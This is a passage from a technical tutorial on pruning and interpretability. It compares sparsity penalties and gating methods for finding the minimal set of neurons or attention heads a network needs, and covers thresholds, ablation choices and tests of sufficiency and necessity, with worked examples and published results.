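The choice of penalty hardly matters if the network will be retrained, unless p is very small, but it matters a great deal for studying the remaining neurons as they are. The channels removed under transformed L1 at k = 1 contributed almost nothing, while those removed under L1 were still necessary.

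The poor result for p = 1/2 probably has to do with subgradient descent. At s = 0.0001 the slope of √s is 50, so a single step can overshoot zero and leave the factor further from zero than before. The comparison also favours transformed L1 somewhat. Bui and colleagues used the same λ for every penalty on this network, but near zero transformed L1 is twice as steep as L1 when k = 1 and three times as steep when k = 0.5. A stronger L1 penalty might have closed part of the gap. Their L1 baseline also wasn't a pure L1 penalty, because they trained the weights too, and weight decay lowers the effective power towards 2/3.

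The advantage also depends on the network. In ResNet-164, accuracy stayed fairly stable after pruning under almost every penalty, including L1.

### Pushing factors apart

Polarisation changes the aim from shrinking all factors to separating them into two groups. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Neuron-level Structured Pruning using Polarization Regularizer*, restrict each factor to the range from 0 to an upper limit, which they set to 1, and use the penalty

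R = Σ ( t|sᵢ| − |sᵢ − s̄| )

where s̄ is the average factor and t is a setting. The first term is L1. The second rewards factors for being far from the average.

They prove that, with no loss term, R is lowest when a share 1/2 − t/4 of the factors is at the upper limit and the rest are at zero, for t between −2 and 2. With ten neurons and t = 1.2, the predicted share is 20%. If two factors are at 1 and eight are at 0, the average is 0.2, the first term is 2.4 and the distances from the average add up to 3.2, so R = 2.4 − 3.2 = −0.8. R is higher with one or three factors at 1 (−0.6) and with all ten at zero (0).

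The theorem also shows that the number of nonzero factors that minimizes the penalty depends on t and not on the task, which is a weakness. In real training the number also depends on the loss, and no formula gives it, so Zhuang and colleagues search over λ and t until the network reaches the size they want, which takes about five trial runs. The penalty can raise factors as well as lower them, which makes them harder to interpret, because a factor near 1 may partly reflect the penalty.

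In histograms of the scaling factors for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, L1 leaves many factors close to the pruning threshold on both sides, so a slightly different threshold would remove different neurons. Polarisation produces the intended wide gap between a peak near zero and the larger factors. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 pruned using polarisation reached 75.63% accuracy with 54% less computation, compared with 74.88% accuracy and 53% less computation using L1.

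A method can produce a clean gap and still put the wrong neurons on each side of it. *Receding Neuron Importances for Structured Pruning* (Suteu and Guo, 2022) trained networks with several methods under the same settings and pruned them much more heavily. With 50% of VGG-16's filters removed, polarisation was slightly more accurate than L1 on CIFAR-10, at 94.27% to 93.96%. With 90% removed, L1 was ahead after fine-tuning, at 89.15% to 88.37%.

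Suteu and Guo's alternative mainly shrinks the factors of weak neurons. They write each factor as f = logistic(γ), which keeps it between 0 and 1, and penalise it by f(1 − log f). The slope of this penalty with respect to f is −log f, which is about 3 at f = 0.05 and 0.05 at f = 0.95. A further setting shifts the point at which the penalty starts to act. The distribution of factors again has two peaks, but the penalty barely changes the large factors.

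On CIFAR-100, with 90% of VGG-16's filters removed, this method beat L1 and polarisation by about 30 percentage points. But removing the same percentage of filters from every layer also beat those two methods, and on ImageNet it beat Suteu and Guo's method too. They attribute the worst failures to removing too many filters from the early layers. If factors in different layers aren't comparable, changing the shape of the penalty can't fix that.

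### Random gates

The penalties described so far only approximate the number of neurons kept. Louizos and colleagues use random gates, which make it possible to penalize the expected number directly.

Their hard concrete gate has one trainable number, θ, for each neuron. At each training step, the method draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

r = logistic((log u − log(1 − u) + θ)/T)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2r − 0.1))

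with T = 2/3 in their experiments. The neuron's output is then multiplied by z. Since r lies between 0 and 1, stretching it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cutting off the ends makes z exactly 0 or exactly 1 a good part of the time. With θ = 0, for example, u = 0.1 gives z = 0, u = 0.3 gives 0.16, and u = 0.9 gives 1.

The probability that the gate is open at all is

p = logistic(θ + 1.6)

where 1.6 comes from T and the stretch. The expected L0 cost is λ times the sum of these probabilities. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to z and η is the learning rate, the update is

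θ ← θ − η[1.8 · r(1 − r) · g + λp(1 − p)]

except that the first term is zero whenever z is exactly 0 or 1.

That exception is one source of instability. At θ = −4 the gate is closed in about 92% of draws, and in those draws the loss has no influence on θ while the penalty keeps lowering it. The other source is noise. Louizos and colleagues save computation by drawing only one value per gate for each batch of examples, but this makes the gradient more variable.

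It also matters whether the penalty counts weights or neurons. When one gate controls a group of weights, Louizos and colleagues multiply its penalty by the number of weights in the group. They tested a digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, with gates on the inputs as well. A single λ left 219 inputs, 214 neurons in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second, with an error of 1.4%. Neurons in the second hidden layer have only ten outgoing weights each, so removing them reduced the penalty only slightly. A separate λ for each layer left 266 inputs and hidden layers of 88 and 33 neurons, with an error of 1.8%. Someone looking for the fewest neurons should give every gate the same penalty.

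After training, a fixed value replaces the random gate:

ẑ = min(1, max(0, 1.2 · logistic(θ) − 0.1))

A neuron's final factor is zero only if θ is below about −2.4, the value at which its gate is closed in 69% of training draws. A gate that is closed in 60% of draws adds only 0.4 to the expected count of open gates, but its neuron stays in the final network with a factor of about 0.04. The network can therefore look sparse during training but have no removable neurons at the end.

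In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) ran into this problem with gates on single weights. In a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, they matched the training sparsity that Louizos and colleagues had reported, but none of the final weights were zero. On ImageNet, hundreds of ResNet-50 runs produced either networks with full accuracy and no sparsity or sparse networks that performed close to random guessing. The same method worked on a Transformer for translation, and gates on whole neurons might also behave differently.

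Later work has tried to stabilise these gates. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) replaces the tuned penalty with a constraint on sparsity. It also examines two problems in residual networks, the gates' learning rate and a loophole in weight decay. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026), which models how materials respond to load, draws random gates only in the first forward pass and uses the fixed formula after that. This removes the noise and the mismatch between the training and final networks, but a gate at exactly zero then gets no gradient from the loss, so it can't reopen.

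### Step-function gates

A simpler gate is fully open or fully closed at every step. It has a trainable number τ, and its value m is 1 if τ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Like the L0 count, this step function gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The usual solution is a surrogate gradient: the network runs with the real step function, but the gradient calculation substitutes the slope q(τ) of a smoother function, such as the logistic function. The update is

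τ ← τ − η · q(τ) · (g + λ)

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to m. Setting q to 1 everywhere gives the straight-through estimator. Gao and colleagues use step-function gates in their searches for the parts of a language model that serve one task.

Louizos and colleagues point out that the straight-through gradient is biased. In the one-neuron example, the bias makes the gate of a useful neuron keep closing and reopening. When the gate is open, the slope of (a/2)(m − 1)² is zero, so only the penalty acts and τ falls. When the gate is closed, the slope is −a, so τ rises if a is larger than λ. For a = 2 and λ = 0.1, each step lowers τ by 0.1η with the gate open and raises it by 1.9η with the gate closed, so the gate is open 95% of the time. In general, it is open for a fraction 1 − λ/a of the steps, which is also the value an ordinary factor takes under L1.

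The flicker makes the final core depend partly on when training stops, and a lower learning rate only slows it down. The gate can also keep a neuron that should be removed under the exact count, because the surrogate gradient uses the slope at one end of the range instead of the actual difference in loss between an open and a closed gate. With a = 0.15 and λ = 0.1, removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.075 and lowers the penalty by 0.1, so it should be removed, but its gate stays open a third of the time.

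### A guarantee for small ReLU networks

None of these methods guarantees the fewest neurons in a real network. A guarantee does exist in a narrower setting, from Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*. They consider networks with one input x, one hidden layer and one output:

f(x) = Σ vₖ · ReLU(wₖx + bₖ) + cx + d

Among the networks that fit all N data points exactly, training should find the one with the lowest lp path norm, Σ|wₖvₖ|^p. Because this penalty uses the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, it avoids the rescaling problem. The theorem states that for any p strictly between 0 and 1, a network with the lowest path norm needs at most N − 2 active neurons. With p = 1, networks that tie for the lowest path norm can have arbitrarily many.

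A ReLU network can fit the points (0,0), (1,0), (2,1) and (3,3) with one neuron or with 100. Each neuron bends the graph at one place, and |wₖvₖ| is the size of the change in slope there. The single neuron, 2·ReLU(x − 1.5), changes the slope by 2 at x = 1.5. The 100 neurons each change it by 0.02, at places spaced evenly between x = 1 and x = 2. The L1 path norm is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't favor either solution. With p = 1/2, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41, for the single neuron and 100 × √0.02, or about 14.1, for the 100 neurons.

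The bound of N − 2 would allow two neurons here, so a network can satisfy it without being minimal. Nakhleh and Nowak also prove that the solution has the fewest possible neurons when p is below some value p*, which depends on the data, but they give no efficient way to calculate p*. For inputs with more than one dimension, the bound becomes N neurons. A small enough p then minimises the number of non-zero incoming weights and biases, which may not minimise the number of neurons.

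The theorem assumes an exact fit, a global minimum and, in the one-dimensional case, an unpenalized linear term cx + d. Gradient descent may not reach the global minimum, and the penalty's steep slope near zero makes it more likely to get stuck. However, Nakhleh and Nowak recovered the sparsest network in one synthetic one-dimensional test, using a proximal method with p = 0.4. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or networks with several outputs. It also assumes that training can move every bend in the graph, so it doesn't apply directly to a search that freezes the weights and trains only the factors.

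The choice of penalty therefore remains mostly empirical, and the most useful guide is knowing how each one tends to fail.

| Penalty | Strength | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with subgradient descent | Simple, with one setting | Many factors lie near the threshold, and accuracy collapses on pruning |
| L1 with a proximal step | Exact zeros, and neurons can return | The loss drops sharply when the surviving factors go back to 1 |
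| lp with p below 1 | Less shrinkage of strong neurons | Accuracy falls before any pruning, or survivors change with the starting values |
| Transformed L1 | Best accuracy without retraining in the VGG-19 comparison | With large k, pruning damages accuracy as it does under L1 |
| Polarisation | A clear gap between kept and removed neurons | The number of survivors follows t whatever the task |
| Hard concrete gate | Penalises the expected count directly | Many gates that are often closed in training stay above zero in the final network |
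| Step-function gate | Every step tests a network with neurons fully on or off | Gates still open and close at the end of training |

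## Setting the threshold and testing what remains

After training, most factors are neither exactly 0 nor exactly 1, so we need a threshold to decide which neurons to keep. The simplest method is to plot the factors and put the threshold in a gap. In the exclusive-or network trained with λ = 0.1, C has a factor of 0 and the others lie between 0.81 and 0.91, so any threshold between 0.01 and 0.8 removes only C.

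Larger networks may have no such gap. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) trained a gate for each connection between the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, an early language model. With their own sampling method, nearly all the gates ended far from the cut-off, so the exact cut-off hardly mattered. With hard concrete gates, many had not settled after 10,000 batches, but keeping or dropping those connections generally made little difference to performance. A missing gap is therefore a reason to measure the loss at several thresholds, though it doesn't prove that the search failed.

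Another rule removes a fixed percentage of the channels. To remove 35%, Bui and colleagues set the threshold at the 35th percentile of all the factors in the network. This suits an engineer with a fixed memory limit, but the size of the core is then chosen in advance, so it doesn't show how many neurons the task requires.

A percentile threshold can also remove neurons that still matter. In *Simultaneously Learning Architectures and Features of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2019) trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 with Network Slimming and removed 70% of its filters. Accuracy fell from 93.30% to 32.54% before any fine-tuning, even though the removed filters' factors made up only 2.88% of the total. No layer was empty, so accuracy probably fell because many of the removed filters had small factors but still contributed to the result. Wang and colleagues avoid the drop by setting the lowest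 factors to exactly zero during training and gradually raising the share of zeros, so that the training loss reflects each removal while the weights can still adapt. Removing 70% of their network's filters changed its accuracy from 93.88% to 93.89%.

The best rule for finding a core is to search for the smallest size that meets a target loss. Gao and colleagues do this by bisection after training, because the number of components left on after training can differ substantially from the number needed. We rank the neurons by their factors, keep the top half and measure the loss. If it meets the target, we try a quarter, and if not, three quarters, and so on. For VGG-19's 5,504 channels, this takes about 13 measurements.

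Bisection relies on the loss never rising as more neurons are kept, which Li and Janson point out may not hold. It also considers only one ranking. In the exclusive-or network, with zero as the replacement value, the best single neuron is D (loss 0.5) but the best pair is A and B (loss 0.2775), so no single ranking can produce both. It is therefore worth ablating each surviving neuron in turn after bisection. Gao and colleagues' search left a few components that had a negligible effect on the loss, and they removed these components by hand.

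### One threshold or one per layer

Suppose a network's first hidden layer has four neurons with factors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04, and its second has six neurons with factors between 0.2 and 0.7. Removing the 40% of neurons with the smallest factors removes the entire first layer. The network then gives the same output for every input, unless some connection bypasses that layer. Yet the rescaling problem alone could explain the four small factors.

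*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) uses the term layer-collapse for pruning that removes all the weights in one layer while other layers still have weights that could be removed. That paper prunes single weights, but the same thing happens with channels. Bui and colleagues trained VGG-19 five times on each dataset with an L1 penalty and raised the share of removed channels in steps of 10%. At least one of the five networks had an empty layer at 80% on CIFAR-10, at 60% on CIFAR-100 and at 90% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The safe percentage therefore depends on the task as well as the network. When Wang and colleagues removed 70% of the filters from a VGG-19 trained without any penalty, some layers kept too few filters and the network failed completely.

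A network can still fail when every layer keeps some neurons. With the lp penalty at p = 1/4, Bui and colleagues could remove 90% of the channels on CIFAR-10 without emptying a layer, but accuracy was very sensitive to the removal.

A separate percentile for each layer prevents empty layers, but it assumes that every layer has the same share of dispensable neurons. *Pruning neural networks without any data* reports that a global threshold performs far better than a per-layer one, partly because the share removed can vary between layers. A uniform percentage also affects small layers most. Removing 90% of the neurons leaves 51 in a layer of 512 but only one in a layer of ten. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) makes this point about single weights and describes a compromise, a global threshold with a minimum number retained in each layer. However, when a layer ends exactly at its minimum, the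 experimenter's setting determined its size, as it did for the layers that Liu and colleagues halved in every round.

### What to put in place of a removed neuron

The usual choices for the held value of a removed neuron are zero, its mean over a dataset, its value on another input, and the constant that gives the lowest loss. For the exclusive-or network, the rise in loss from ablating one neuron at a time is:

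| Replacement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.355 | 0.903 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Value on a randomly drawn input | 0.905 | 1.354 | 0.0038 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.453 | 0.677 | 0.0019 | 0 |
| Best constant | 0.453 | 0.677 | 0.0019 | 0 |

Setting a neuron's output to zero makes A appear more important than B, but every other choice of replacement makes B appear more important. A's average output is 0.95, so setting it to zero removes the information A carries and also lowers every answer.

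The mean is the best constant here because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons and the loss is a squared error. In deeper networks, it can be a poor choice. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the rest, and later layers compute |h − 1| from its output h. The result is 1 for both values, so the difference between them has no effect. Replacing h with a constant 0 or 2 leaves the result unchanged, but replacing it with its mean of 1 changes the result to 0 on every input, which makes the neuron look important.

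Li and Janson distinguish two effects of replacing a component's value. Deletion removes information about the input, which is the effect we want to measure. Spoofing does damage by supplying misleading information. If a classifier relies entirely on one component to distinguish two equally common inputs, deleting the information should leave it assigning 50% probability to each, for a loss of about 0.69. Copying in the component's value from the other input instead makes the classifier fully confident in the wrong answer, so the loss is infinite.

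Their method, optimal ablation, replaces each removed component with the constant that minimises the gap between the ablated model's predictions and the original's. They start each constant at the mean and improve it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. By definition, no other replacement that is independent of the input can give a smaller gap. If the constants are trained alongside gates, each constant should change only when its gate is fully closed, since training it with the gate half open would fit it to a mixture of the constant and the real output.

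The test used GPT-2 small and sentences about two people, which the model has to complete with the name of the person who receives something. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant raised the loss 11% as much as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as using its value from another input, and 33% as much as using its mean. Most of the importance that the older methods measured therefore came from spoofing.

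The choice of ablation method also affects the size of the core. With 1,000 of 32,491 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best under mean ablation, and 88% lower than the best under replacement from random inputs. A given target loss therefore requires fewer connections under optimal ablation. The gap was wider for smaller circuits. A circuit that earlier researchers had assembled by hand for this task looks far from minimal under the other replacements, where circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower. Under optimal ablation, a search could lower the loss by only 29% at the same size.

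Li and Janson acknowledge that the best constants may activate a mechanism that the model didn't previously rely on for the task, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain the original model. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. Training the network with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, would make zero a neutral replacement, but it changes the model and encourages it to spread the same work over many neurons.

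When a component's activation is replaced with its activation on another input, the result depends on which input is used. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, a language model has to recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name intact, and the test misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Mean ablation, which freezes components at their mean over the training distribution, detects that part. A stricter standard is that setting a component outside the core to any value it takes during ordinary operation should not disrupt the task. Gao and colleagues found this standard much harder to meet than mean ablation.

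### What to do with the surviving factors

The survivors' factors usually differ from 1, and there are three ways to deal with them. Folding multiplies each factor into the neuron's outgoing weights, which preserves the output of the trained, thresholded network exactly. Resetting puts each factor back to 1. Refitting keeps the same neurons but trains their factors again without the penalty. In the exclusive-or network, where A, B and D survive at λ = 0.1, the results are:

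| Treatment | Factors of A, B and D | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 0.91, 0.81, 0.84 | 0.028 |
| Reset | 1, 1, 1 | 0.0025 |
| Refit | 1.04, 1.05, 1.01 | 0.0014 |

At a tolerance of 0.002, the core passes only with refitting. Folding the scaling factors into the weights keeps the shrinkage that L1 causes, so it works best after a refit or with a penalty that shrinks strong neurons only slightly. Resetting the factors to 1 is better for describing the original network, while refitting is better for compression because it recovers some of what the removed neurons contributed, with little extra compute.

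Gao and colleagues use a milder refit that only rescales and shifts the pruned model's final scores. They do this because the model's confidence is often badly off, though they are unsure whether it is justified in general. In one circuit they also rescaled two internal components by hand, and they warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, in which a network stores several concepts across the same components. For one of the two, a later layer seemed only to amplify a signal from an earlier one. They checked this by replacing the later layer's contribution with a linear function of the earlier one. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so most of what the later layer added was redundant.

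Retraining the weights restores much more accuracy. Bui and colleagues' L1-trained VGG-19 went from 28% back to 94% after a second full training run, with the original settings and no penalty on the scaling factors. The final accuracy therefore shows that a network of this shape can learn the task, while the 28% is the better measure of what the remaining channels did in the network before pruning. A useful control is to retrain a random selection with the same number of channels in each layer. If it does equally well, the result is due to the layer widths rather than the choice of channels.

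### Testing the core

A core is sufficient if the model can still do the task when everything else is ablated, and necessary if the model can't do the task when the core is ablated. Li and Janson give another reason for sufficiency tests to compare the core's predictions with the full model's instead of with the correct answers. A full model may lose some accuracy on one task to do better on others. A core selected only for correct answers could beat the full model by leaving out the components that lower accuracy on that task, and would then misrepresent how the model handles it.

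Necessity has to be tested separately from sufficiency because networks often contain duplicates. If either of two neurons can supply the answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) includes a case of this kind in a Llama language model with about 3 billion parameters. When all other attention heads were set to zero, one comparison set of heads gave the best accuracy on several target languages, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit under study. The paper suggests that the high accuracy could come from redundancy, or from silencing heads that interfered.

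*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes how to test both properties in two directions. The tests pair a normal input with a corrupted one, which is similar but has a different correct answer or none.

| Input | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Give the core its corrupted activations | The model fails |
| Normal | Give everything else its corrupted activations | The model still succeeds |
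| Corrupted | Give the core its normal activations | The model recovers the normal answer |
| Corrupted | Give everything else its normal activations | The model still fails |

The second and third rows both test sufficiency, but the second is stricter because in the third, the restored signal can pass through components outside the core on its way to the output. Miller and colleagues found that scores for well-known circuits were highly sensitive to details such as the replacement value and whether the test ablates whole components or single connections. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination of these choices, so it is unsafe to compare the published scores directly.

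Removing any large set of neurons does some damage, so a necessity test also needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each circuit with a random set from outside it that has the same size and the same mix of component types. Their measure is

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the core) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 90%, and removing the random set leaves 81% while removing the core leaves 27%, the necessity is 0.6. Circuits were selected on 1,000 examples per task and tested on 200 others. Necessity was clearly positive for most of the six tasks but low for Boolean logic, even though that task's circuits shared many attention heads and feed-forward blocks across examples. Components that a search selects repeatedly may still matter little. For neurons, the random set should also have the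 same number in each layer as the core, since damage to an early layer can affect every later one.

The held-out examples must not be used to select the subnetwork, including setting the threshold and fitting any constants. If a search tunes these on a second set of examples, the final test needs a third set.

Finally, a single core at a single tolerance can mislead, and a curve of loss against size is more informative. With zero as the replacement value and the surviving factors at 1, the best cores of the exclusive-or network have these losses:

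| Neurons kept | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2775 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Any tolerance from 0.0025 to just under 0.2775 gives the same three neurons, so the result doesn't depend on the exact value chosen within that range. When a curve falls smoothly, no size stands out in this way, and the number of neurons kept depends more on the tolerance. Gao and colleagues use curves to compare two language models with equal overall loss, one with mostly zero weights and one ordinary. The first model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ordinary model's at every target loss they tried, which is a stronger result than a difference at one target. We still can't tell from one search's curve whether a different set of neurons would pass the same tests.

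### The whole procedure

1. Choose the task data, the tolerance and the replacement value. Split the data into one part for training the factors, one for choosing the threshold and one for the final test. Near-identical examples in different parts make the final test too easy.
2. Attach a factor of 1 to every neuron, and freeze the weights if the aim is to understand the original network. If the outputs differ from the original's, the factors are in the wrong place.
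3. Train the factors with a penalty. A high loss may only reflect shrinkage, but if it stays high when the large factors are back at 1, the penalty is too strong. If hardly any factors approach zero, it is too weak.
4. Rank the neurons by factor and bisect for the smallest core within the tolerance, with the survivors at 1 and the removed neurons at their replacement value. Measure a few nearby sizes too. If a smaller core has a lower loss than a larger one, bisection may have missed a better size.
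5. Count the survivors in each layer. An empty layer with no bypass means that the threshold has cut the network in two. A layer exactly at a preset minimum needs another run with a lower minimum.
6. If the replacement is the best constant, fit the constants for this core, starting from the means, and repeat the bisection with them. A loss above its value with the means shows that the fitting failed.
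7. Keep the survivors at 1 to describe the original network, or refit and fold their factors for compression. If the core meets the tolerance only after refitting, describe it as a retuned network.
8. Ablate each survivor on its own. If the loss stays within the tolerance, the core isn't minimal. Remove that neuron and test the others again.
9. Test sufficiency on the final part of the data, with a second replacement value as well. A core that passes only on the data used to select it has fitted those examples, and one that passes with only one replacement value depends on that value.
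10. Ablate the core, then several random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. If the random sets do as much damage, the test gives no evidence that the core is necessary.
11. Repeat steps 4 to 10 at several tolerances and plot loss against size. If a slight change in tolerance replaces much of the core, don't treat any one version as the answer.
12. For compression only, retrain the weights without the penalty, and report the accuracy before and after. If a random selection with the same layer widths retrains equally well, the factors have not identified especially useful neurons.

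## Isolating the neurons that serve one task

A pruned image classifier still has to recognise every class, so its core must contain the neurons that each class needs. Someone studying how a language model closes a quotation mark needs much less of the network. The definition of a core depends on the task only through the dataset, so narrowing the dataset can shrink the core. For example, leaving the input (1,1) out of the exclusive-or data shrank the core from A, B and D to A and D. To find the neurons that serve one behaviour, the method freezes the weights, attaches a gate to every neuron, and trains the gates only on examples of that behaviour.

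When the dataset is narrow, it is important to specify which data is used to compute a removed neuron's average. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on every example of the task but averages 0.05 over ordinary text, because it detects the kind of text in which the task occurs. Fixing the neuron at its task average changes nothing, so the search will discard it. If it is fixed at 0.05 instead, its signal is lost, and the search will keep it if later neurons rely on that signal.

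### Gated attention heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) put gates on the attention heads of translation models. These models have an encoder, which processes the English sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. The encoder has 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. Before pruning, the team looked for heads with a recognisable function. They called a head positional if its strongest attention went to the same neighbouring position, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if it linked words in a grammatical relation, such as verb and object, at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance. One head in the first layer mostly attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

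They then gave each encoder head a hard concrete gate and continued training from the trained English–Russian model. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the encoder's work, but let the encoder's weights change. With ten encoder heads left, the model stayed within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. On film subtitles, a model with four heads came within 0.25 points of the full model. A subtitle model with 17 heads still had every type of head the team had identified.

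Under heavier pruning, positional heads also took on tracking grammatical relations, which they could do because their weights were still being trained. The last few heads left are therefore weak evidence of how the original encoder divided functions among its heads. The model also performed only this one task, so the search was still closer to compression than to isolating one behaviour.

A simplified mathematical model suggests why so many heads can be removed. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies one attention layer with H heads on data with F hidden features, and finds that about H − F heads are removable, leaving roughly one per feature.

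### Searching a frozen language model

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) studied what BERT, a language model that turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, had learned about grammar. The usual method, probing, trains a small classifier on those numbers to predict something like each word's part of speech. But a classifier that succeeds may have learned the task itself instead of relying on what BERT had learned. Cao and colleagues instead froze all of BERT's original weights and trained hard concrete gates inside it, with only a simple output layer on top. They left the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half, and then held it constant.

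As a control, they repeated the search on BERT with random weights, first keeping its trained word representations and then randomising those too. The table compares one gate per neuron with a classifier that has one hidden layer.

| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random weights, trained word representations | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Gates | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
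| | Classifier | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical structure | Gates | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Classifier | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people and places | Gates | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Classifier | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The gates do better than the classifier on every task in the trained model. Cao and colleagues also argue that gates are less able to learn a task on their own, but the evidence is mixed. The gates do much worse than the classifier only on names when all the weights are random, and they do slightly better on parts of speech even in random networks.

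In the control, a network with random inner weights, gates and an output layer still reached 87.5% on parts of speech, partly because a word's part of speech can often be predicted from the word alone. Finding a working subnetwork therefore doesn't prove that training put the skill there. The locations of the surviving weights are more informative. In trained BERT, they were concentrated in lower layers for parts of speech and in higher layers for names, while in the randomised encoder they were spread evenly.

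*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reuses the method with a final threshold that sets every gate to 0 or 1. Gao and colleagues say that the circuits the method finds in ordinary dense models are too large for a person to interpret directly.

### Whether two tasks use the same parts

We can learn a separate set of gates for each task and compare the sets. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) did this in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* with gates on individual weights. They regard neurons as wires that several computations can share while using different weights, so comparing neurons could overstate the overlap. Each gate is either fully open or fully closed, so it cannot rescale a weight. Its state is random during training, with a 90% chance of being open at the start.

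In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to output both a + b and c + d, each modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A network could save weights by learning addition once and using it for both sums. After training, they found the weights needed for each sum, then tested those weights alone and the network without them. The table gives the accuracy for a feedforward network and for an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several time steps.

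| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for c + d | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 1%. Both networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. When addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, they shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the data enters and leaves than on how similar the operations are. A core for "addition" may therefore include only one of several copies of the operation.

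Another experiment shows that a search can remove weights that a network needs for cases missing from the dataset. The team trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, using training data that included all combinations. They then trained the gates on examples that contained "jump" alone but none of its combinations. The resulting subnetworks did poorly on those combinations, although the full networks could handle them. In the LSTM, the search had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the jump move. The task data should therefore include every variation that the conclusion is meant to cover.

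The same method found weights in image classifiers that served a single class. Gates trained on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes removed weights needed to recognise the tenth, so accuracy on that class fell sharply while accuracy on the others changed little. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

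### Gates for a single input

The narrowest possible dataset is one example. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, learn a separate set of factors for each image. They call the surviving channels the image's critical data routing path. With the classifier's weights frozen, they minimise

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σ λₖ, with every λₖ ≥ 0

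where pᵢ is the full network's probability for class i, qᵢ is the gated network's, and λₖ is the factor on channel k. The method needs no correct label, because the aim is to reproduce the network's prediction even when it is wrong. All factors start at 1. The search takes 30 gradient steps with γ = 0.05 and keeps the version with the lowest loss among those that leave the top prediction unchanged.

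In VGG-16, these paths contained 13.5% of the channels on average. A search that repeatedly removed the 2% of channels with the smallest weights, and stopped once the prediction changed, kept 89%. The comparison somewhat favors the learned factors, because they could rise as high as 10 to make up for missing channels, while the search could only remove channels. Switching off the most important 1% of each path, which is 0.13% of the whole network, lowered accuracy by about 34%. There was no comparison with random channels, though switching off a random 0.13% would be unlikely to lower accuracy as much.

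Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, object that a subnetwork can reproduce a prediction using neurons that were inactive when the original network made it. Removing one neuron changes the inputs of the next layer, which can activate a ReLU neuron that had been outputting zero. This can happen in a network with only five neurons, where both inputs are 1 and the output is 0.5G + 0.5H + K.

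| Neuron | Formula | Output in the intact network | Output with only E and K kept | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | ReLU(x₁) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F | ReLU(x₂) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G | ReLU(F) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| H | ReLU(F) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| K | ReLU(E − 2F) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The intact network outputs 1 through F, G and H. Keeping only E and K also gives 1, with two neurons instead of three, so a search for the smallest subnetwork should select them, even though K is inactive in the intact network and E has no effect on its output.

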